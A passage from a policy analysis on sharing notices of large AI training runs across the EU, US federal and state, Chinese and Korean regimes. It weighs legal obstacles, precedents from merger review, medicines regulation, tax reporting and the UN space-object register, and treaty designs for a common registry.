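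A state law can also fail because it interferes with the President's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with the President's efforts to settle claims on those policies by negotiation. The current administration opposes state AI laws and treats the most capable models as a matter of national security, so it could make a similar argument against an agreement between California and the EU. A written federal policy that conflicted with the agreement would strengthen its case.

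California's safest course is to publish more. If the legislature required developers to include a compute figure and training dates in their transparency reports, foreign officials could read that information without any agreement with the state.

### China's data-security and state-secrets laws

Anyone can copy the entries that the CAC publishes, but Chinese law may restrict sending the documents behind them abroad. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An international secretariat probably does not count as a law enforcement body, though a foreign regulator that can fine companies might.

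Companies also need a security assessment from the CAC before they send "important data" abroad. This means data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. Under rules issued in March 2024, a company can generally assume that its data don't fall into this category unless the authorities have said otherwise. But the authorities could classify plans for large training runs as important data at any time.

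China's revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An unpublished filing could easily count as a work secret, in which case a CAC official would need permission from superiors to share it.

None of this is an absolute ban. Article 36 also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. This gives Beijing a legal basis for an exchange if it wants one, though it would probably expect comparable information in return. The United States has no compulsory notices of training runs to offer, and the EU could send its notices to the CAC only after concluding a confidentiality arrangement.

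### Company waivers in merger review

When two global companies merge, several competition authorities may review the deal, and each must keep the companies' documents secret. The companies often sign waivers that let authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission compare what they have received. The American authorities published a model waiver in 2013. A waiver normally covers a single deal, and the documents remain secret from everyone else.

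An AI developer could sign a similar waiver when it gives notice of a model, allowing the AI Office to send five or six facts to named authorities or to a registry. This would remove most of the difficulty in the EU and under the Trade Secrets Act. For reports under the Defense Production Act, BIS would need a consent rule like the one for arms exporters. A waiver would not change the limits on California's dealings with other countries or replace official approval in China.

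Developers would also have less incentive to sign waivers than merging companies do. Merging companies sign because they cannot complete the deal until the authorities clear it, and they want quick, compatible decisions. Developers do not need clearance to train a model. Governments could encourage them to sign by accepting one shared notice in place of several filings, but most would have to change their laws first. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could still refuse, so a registry that relied on waivers would miss some of the runs most important to record.

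### Confidentiality commitments between medicines regulators

Medicines regulators rely less on companies' consent. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations allow the agency to give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information about a product. The foreign regulator must first show in writing that it has the legal power to keep the information secret and promise to do so. The FDA must also either have the company's permission or find that disclosure would serve public health. Trade secrets about manufacturing have stricter protection.

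The rule also deals with the problem Article 78 leaves open. It treats staff of certain international organisations, such as those that coordinate public health work, as foreign officials if both the organisation and the employee make the written commitment. Legislators could copy this approach to let an international registry's staff read the entries.

The EU could make similar commitments now under Article 78. An American AI agency would probably need new authority from Congress, with a required finding about public safety instead of public health. Progress might be slow. The FDA and its European counterparts have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, but the FDA did not commit to sharing complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, until 2017.

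Medicines regulators also tend to share information about particular products, inspections or safety concerns. That approach would suit an incident report or a dispute about one model better than a steady flow of notices.

### Automatic exchange of tax reports

Tax authorities already exchange company filings automatically. A multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million files a country-by-country report, usually with the tax authority where its parent company is based. The report gives the group's revenue, profit, tax and number of employees in each country. The tax authority then sends the report to the other participating countries where the group operates. The first exchanges took place in 2018.

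The OECD designed the standard form and supports the transmission system. It publishes anonymised statistics but does not keep a central database of the companies' reports. National authorities exchange the reports under international agreements that require secrecy and limit how the reports can be used. For example, tax officials may use a report to decide which companies to examine, but not as the sole basis for a tax bill.

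The exchange of country-by-country tax reports is the closest precedent for sharing notices of training runs. A similar arrangement for those notices would fit the wording of Article 78 of the EU AI Act fairly well because the recipients would be national authorities. It also would not require every country to join the same agreement. The United States has not signed the multilateral agreement on the tax reports and exchanges them under bilateral arrangements instead. If a parent company's home country does not take part, other countries can require a local subsidiary to file the report. The EU's notification duty already does something similar by covering American developers directly.

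But AI regulators lack several things that tax authorities had. Governments agreed on a revenue threshold and a standard form before tax authorities began exchanging reports, and they could build on older tax treaties. They also inspect one another's secrecy laws and computer security, and can withhold data from a country that falls short. AI regulators would also need to exchange filings much faster. Tax authorities normally have 15 months after the end of a company's financial year to exchange its report, and in that time a developer could train, release and replace a model.

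### Theft from a central store

A database of confidential filings from several countries would attract spies, because one successful break-in could reveal several companies' plans. BIS called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive". Tax agencies already face this danger. In July 2019, a hacker stole records on millions of people from Bulgaria's revenue agency. That autumn, Switzerland counted Bulgaria among the countries that did not meet its data security standards and withheld the bank account data it would otherwise have sent.

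The usual reply is that a registry needs only limited information. National authorities can withhold the material that would help a thief most: weights, source code, test results and descriptions of a company's security. The strength of this reply depends on when the registry receives each fact.

| Field | Value to a thief before release | Value to a thief after release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, since most large developers are known | None |
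| Model name or number | Low, especially if it is only a code | None |
| Compute | High, because it reveals the scale of the next model | Moderate, if the developer has not published it |
| Training dates | High, because they indicate when new weights will exist | Low |
| Country and cloud provider | Moderate, because they narrow the search for the data centre | Low to moderate |

The reply is persuasive for released models. A competitor might learn that its estimate of a rival's compute was wrong, but could not copy the model. An advance notice is more dangerous. A spy who knew that a developer would finish a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March would know when to try to steal the weights.

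Direct exchange between governments would still carry a risk of theft, because each participant would hold a copy of every entry it received and a thief could target the country with the weakest security. Governments would reduce this risk more by delaying and limiting what they send. The authority that received an advance notice could share only a reference number and the date of the notice. It could release the compute figure and training dates after the run ended, and name the country without identifying the data centre. Until the run ended, other governments would know that it existed but would have to ask about its size.

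Governments should not rely on good security to make up for sending too much information. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A government deciding whether to share a field from a filing should therefore consider what would happen if that field leaked.

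## One training run filed under every regime, and the common record that results

The imaginary 400-billion-parameter model takes 1.11 × 10^26 operations to train, or 1.19 × 10^26 counting its private synthetic data. Suppose an American company with annual revenue above $500 million trains this model in 2027 and sells it in the EU. The company estimates the compute and reserves the chips on 1 February. Pre-training lasts from 1 May to the end of July, and reinforcement learning runs through August. Staff use the model internally from September, and customers get access on 15 November.

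### Who would hear, and when

The table shows what the company would have told BIS if the bureau had adopted the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024), next to what EU and Californian law require now. It assumes that the company trains no other large model, has signed the EU's code of practice and sends its summaries of internal risk at the end of each quarter.

| Date | BIS, under the proposed rule | EU AI Office | Cal OES and the public |
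|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 February 2027 | Nothing | Notice giving 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the method of estimation | Nothing |
| 15 April | Notice of a planned run | Nothing | Nothing |
| About 15 May | Answers to BIS's questions | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 July | Notice that the run is under way | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 September | Nothing | Nothing | Confidential summary of any assessed risks from internal use |
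| 15 October | Notice for the quarter in which training ended | Nothing | Nothing |
| By 15 November | Nothing | Report on the model | Public transparency report |
| January 2028 to July 2029 | Seven quarterly confirmations of no new activity | Updates and any incident reports | Further summaries and any incident reports |

The AI Office would hear of the model 75 days before training began, and BIS would have heard 16 days before. The Californian public would learn of it 76 days after training ended. Filings in New York and Illinois would add company disclosure statements and more copies of the risk summaries, but would not reveal the model any earlier.

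If the company had counted reinforcement learning as a separate run, both runs would have fallen below the threshold and BIS might have received no notice. The rule's other test, for computing clusters, would not have required one. At the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes, four months of training would occupy about 21,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their combined peak speed is about 2.1 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the cluster threshold.

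In California, the company would count as a frontier developer from 1 May, because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The model would not become a frontier model until about 9 August, when reinforcement learning took the total past that figure. The September summary is therefore the first filing that might concern the model, and the company would not have to name it there.

The recipients would also receive reports of different accidents. Suppose that on 1 December the model breaks into a customer's servers and copies files, but nobody is hurt. According to CSIS, the EU's code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office should therefore have a report by 6 December, but Cal OES would probably not receive one.

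Even someone who could read all these filings might struggle to connect them. The February notice would give a compute figure but might not name the product, and the November report would name the product without repeating the figure. The company's name would be enough to match them if it trained only one large model a year, but if it trained two, the registry's staff would have to guess which notice belonged to which product. A reference number issued in February and printed in the November report would solve this. Chinese apps already display a filing number for a similar purpose.

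### A Chinese developer that publishes its weights

Suppose a Chinese company trains the same model on the same dates and lets anyone in the world download the weights on 15 November. It would not have to file anything in China about the training run. If it also offered a chatbot to the Chinese public, it would complete the algorithm and generative AI filings, and the service would appear on the CAC's list around its launch. If it published only the weights, the companies that built public services on them would probably have to file instead.

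Like its American competitor, the company would have to notify the AI Office by 15 February if it already intended to make the weights available in Europe. The European Commission explains that the AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

The California Legislature defined deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That seems to include offering it for download, so the company would have to publish a transparency report. California might find this requirement hard to enforce if the company had no staff or assets in the state. BIS's developer rule would not have applied to a company organised and operating in China.

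The AI Office would therefore have the best advance record of a Chinese model if Chinese companies send notices, but the Commission has not published figures on whether they do. After release, other companies could fine-tune the weights and sell the results under new names, so a registry would need their filings to include the original model's reference number too.

### A model that stays inside the company

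Now suppose the American company never sells the model and uses it only to help design a successor. BIS would have received the same notices as before, because its rule covered training for any purpose. The AI Office might receive none, since the company could argue that it never intended to place the model on the EU market. If the company changed its mind on 1 October, it would presumably owe a notice by 15 October, six weeks after training ended.

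Cal OES would still receive summaries of any assessments the company had made of the risks from internal use, and would be told of any reportable incident, but the company would not have to publish a transparency report. The American rule, which was never adopted, is therefore the only measure in this comparison that would clearly have put such a model on record before training.

### The regimes compared

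The table below lists what each regime's routine filings supply. An authority with powers of investigation can ask for more.

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Fields supplied | Publicity | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | Run above 10^26 operations | BIS | Quarterly, up to six months ahead | Developer; compute only as "above 10^26" | Confidential | Never adopted |
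| EU | Model above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold | Developer, compute | Notices confidential; list of models due | Binding |
| California | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | Public; Cal OES for incidents and internal risks | At release; risk summaries usually quarterly | Developer, model name, release date | Model reports public, other filings confidential | Binding |
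| New York and Illinois | As in California | Public and state offices | As in California, plus regular company statements | As in California | Model reports and lists of large developers public | Binding from January 2027 |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | Science ministry | During the model's life, with no set notice before training | Developer | No general duty to publish | Binding, fines deferred |
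| China | Public service able to influence opinion | CAC and its local offices | Around launch | Developer, service or model name, approximate launch date | Entries public, documents confidential | Binding |
| US federal review, 2026 | Developer's choice and classified cyber tests | Federal agencies | Before release | Developer, model | Confidential | Voluntary |
| OECD | Developer's choice | OECD | Yearly | Developer | Public | Voluntary |

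Every regime supplies the developer's name. Some also supply a name for the model or service and a date close to its release. Among the duties in force, only the EU's requires a compute figure. No routine filing has to include the training run's start or end date, its country or the cloud provider. No two authorities use the same reference number.

For the American company's model, a registry with access to everything would therefore list the developer, the product's name, a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a release date of 15 November. It would include only approximate dates for the training and no location.

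### Pooling public data

The quickest way to build a registry would be to copy what companies and governments already publish. Its staff could combine American transparency reports, China's lists and the OECD's reports, and add the EU's list when it appears, without any legislature having to act. But the example model would not enter the registry until November, its entry would have no compute figure unless the company chose to publish one, and a model the company never released would never appear.

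Companies could fill some of these gaps. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists facts that a developer could share publicly or with trusted governments before a large run. They include the run's expected dates and compute, and the location, owner and capacity of the cluster. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies need this information for their own planning. Government testing institutes could also reserve staff for the weeks after training ends.

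Dates would also make a compute figure easier to check. Training the example model would take about 21,000 H100 chips over four months, or about 87,000 over one month. If a company declared one month of training on a cluster of 20,000 H100s, officials would know something was wrong with its figures.

Belfield notes that publication could let competitors infer costs and release dates and change their own plans. Naming the cluster could help an attacker, although the largest sites are increasingly hard to hide. Where publication would increase risk, Belfield would give full details only to trusted recipients such as the company's home government. A public registry is therefore better suited to recording models after release than to tracking training runs in progress.

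### One form for several authorities

A developer could instead complete one form and send it to every authority that requires a filing. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) offers countries a similar form for registering satellites. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* describes the form's four parts, including ones for the facts the treaty requires, recommended extra information and a change in who supervises the object.

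Countries adopted much of this form voluntarily. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) draws on questionnaires and interviews with officials from 46 countries and the European Space Agency. Many of the countries had based their national forms on the UN's, and a few had translated it. They found that this made registration easier both at home and with the UN.

An AI form could follow the same plan. Its first part would contain the five fields of the minimum record, and its second would break the compute figure into its components. A third would report changes, such as a sale of the model to another company. This would fit the proposal by McKernon and colleagues that national registries rely mainly on information developers already have.

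California's law already gives large developers a small incentive to follow international standards, because their safety frameworks must describe how they approach incorporating such standards. If a standards body adopted the form, these developers might have to explain how they approached it, but they would not have to use it.

A common form saves work only where there is a duty to file. The example company would complete it in February for the AI Office, but would have no reason to send it to California before November. Authorities would also have to accept the form under their own laws. The AI Office could probably accept it now by treating the fields that Article 52 doesn't require as voluntary. California can accept only a federal standard in place of its own, and only for incident reports.

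### A duty on governments to forward a notice

The strongest design would require governments to pass on a few facts from their national filings. Countries have done this for satellites since the 1970s. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, opened for signature in January 1975, each country that launches an object keeps a national registry and decides what it contains. For every object on that registry, it sends the UN a short notice, which anyone may read. The notice gives:

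- the launching country or countries
- a registration number or other designation
- the date and place of launch
- four figures describing the orbit
- the object's general function

A notice about an AI model could be just as short. It would give compute instead of the orbital figures, and the dates and country of training instead of the launch details. It would also have to name the developer.

The satellite register has worked fairly well. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* reports that governments have registered about 85% of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft launched into Earth orbit or beyond. Even rival governments contribute to it. In February 2026 UNOOSA was processing submissions from China, Russia and the United States.

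The UN register of space objects also began without a treaty. UNOOSA dates the first call for information to a General Assembly resolution of December 1961, almost 15 years before the registration convention took effect. Countries outside the convention can still register objects under the resolution, as Kenya, Thailand and others have done. Governments could likewise start forwarding AI notices voluntarily while they negotiate a binding duty.

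#### What governments should change

The convention requires a notice "as soon as practicable". Officials told UNOOSA that in practice this could mean anything from days to years. A four-month training run would often end before such a notice arrived, so an AI treaty would need a fixed deadline, such as 14 days after the national authority received the filing.

The space notices can also be vague. The space writer Leonard David reports that a paper in *Acta Astronautica* found the information often too general to provide the transparency the system's designers had hoped for. An article from the International Institute of Space Law points out that the convention specifies no consequences for countries that break its rules. An AI treaty could at least require a compute figure instead of a general description, and require a public list of overdue notices.

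Detection is a harder problem. Countries with radar and telescopes can spot a satellite that nobody has registered, and the convention asks them to help identify dangerous objects. Governments have no comparable way to observe a training run. In the 2024 plan for an International AI Agency, Belfield suggests usage reports from the largest data centres and, eventually, inspections. Without something similar, an AI treaty would depend on each government's ability to find undeclared runs in its own territory.

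Governments would also have to agree on who sends the notice when, for example, an American company trains a model in Norway on chips rented from a French provider. Under the space convention, countries involved in one launch jointly decide which of them will register the object. Officials told UNOOSA that they consider who licensed, owns, finances and controls the object. Liability complicates the choice, and some countries with launch sites have reluctantly registered foreign satellites so that they wouldn't go unregistered.

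An AI treaty could avoid case-by-case negotiation by making the developer's home country responsible for notification, with the country that hosts the chips as the fallback. Some countries with launch sites keep, or are considering, supplementary registries of space objects launched from their territory but registered elsewhere. A country with large data centres could keep a similar list of foreign companies' training runs. Comparing that list with the home countries' notices would reveal some of the runs that had not been reported.

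#### What a treaty would add to national law

A country must give one year's written notice to leave the space convention. If the United States had accepted a similar duty for AI, President Trump could still have revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but other governments would have had grounds to demand notices for another year. Although they could not easily have enforced that demand, they would have known when the American entries were due to stop and had time to arrange another source.

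### The amendments each law would need

To forward a notice, a government needs both a filing that contains the right facts and permission to share it. The table lists the main changes.

| Law | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| US federal law | A statute requiring notice before training and allowing officials to send a short version abroad |
| EU AI Act | A reference number, training dates and country in the Article 52 notice; clear coverage of models for internal use; international bodies among the permitted recipients in Article 78 |
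| California's SB 53 | Notice before training, with a compute figure and dates; permission to forward it, preferably through a federal agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Notice before training and permission to forward it; the state office may be able to require model names and compute figures by itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Notice before training and permission to forward it; a list of models and their compute in the yearly audit report |
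| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice before training whenever compute exceeds the threshold, without the two further conditions |
| China's filing rules | A compute trigger that also covers models not offered to the Chinese public, and official approval to send the facts abroad |

The OECD has no law to amend, but its members could add a table of released models to its form.

The EU has the least to change. It already receives a compute figure before training, and the AI Office can request the missing facts until Parliament and the Council amend Article 52. If governments exchanged notices directly under a confidentiality arrangement, the EU could also leave Article 78 unchanged.

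In the United States, a federal statute would achieve more than three state amendments. It could cover developers in every state, and a federal agency could deal with foreign governments without the constitutional difficulties that California would face. Congress would need to add to the FRONTIER Act a requirement for notice before training and permission to forward that notice. State amendments would be a useful substitute if Congress did nothing, but if the bill passed, its override of state law could make them unenforceable.

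The American states and South Korea would also have to lower their registration thresholds to 10^25 operations to cover the same models as the EU, though they could keep 10^26 for their heavier duties.

### The risk of settling for the weakest terms

CSIS calls the duties that American and European frameworks share the "minimum common denominator" that the interested parties would accept. It also describes a "lock-in effect" in which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards the mild final text that California settled on for SB 53.

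The same could happen to a registry. If governments kept only the terms all their laws share, the record would contain little more than developers' names. If they copied California's threshold and timing, the example model would enter the registry in November instead of February, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not enter it. The EU would give up its advance notices in return for information that American companies already publish.

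An AI treaty could follow the space convention, which fixes a minimum notice, leaves each country free to collect more and lets countries send the UN additional information. The treaty could also state that joining it does not require a government to weaken an existing duty. Legislators could still treat the international minimum as sufficient, as New York's did with California's text. Negotiators should therefore start from the EU's threshold and its requirement for notice before training, which are the most useful terms now in force, and add the missing dates, country and reference number.

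Countries with weaker laws would need a reason to accept those terms. Belfield proposes access to advanced chips, which would be a strong incentive for countries that import them. But the plan builds on American export controls, and the United States would struggle to demand notices of training runs from other countries while it has no such duty itself.
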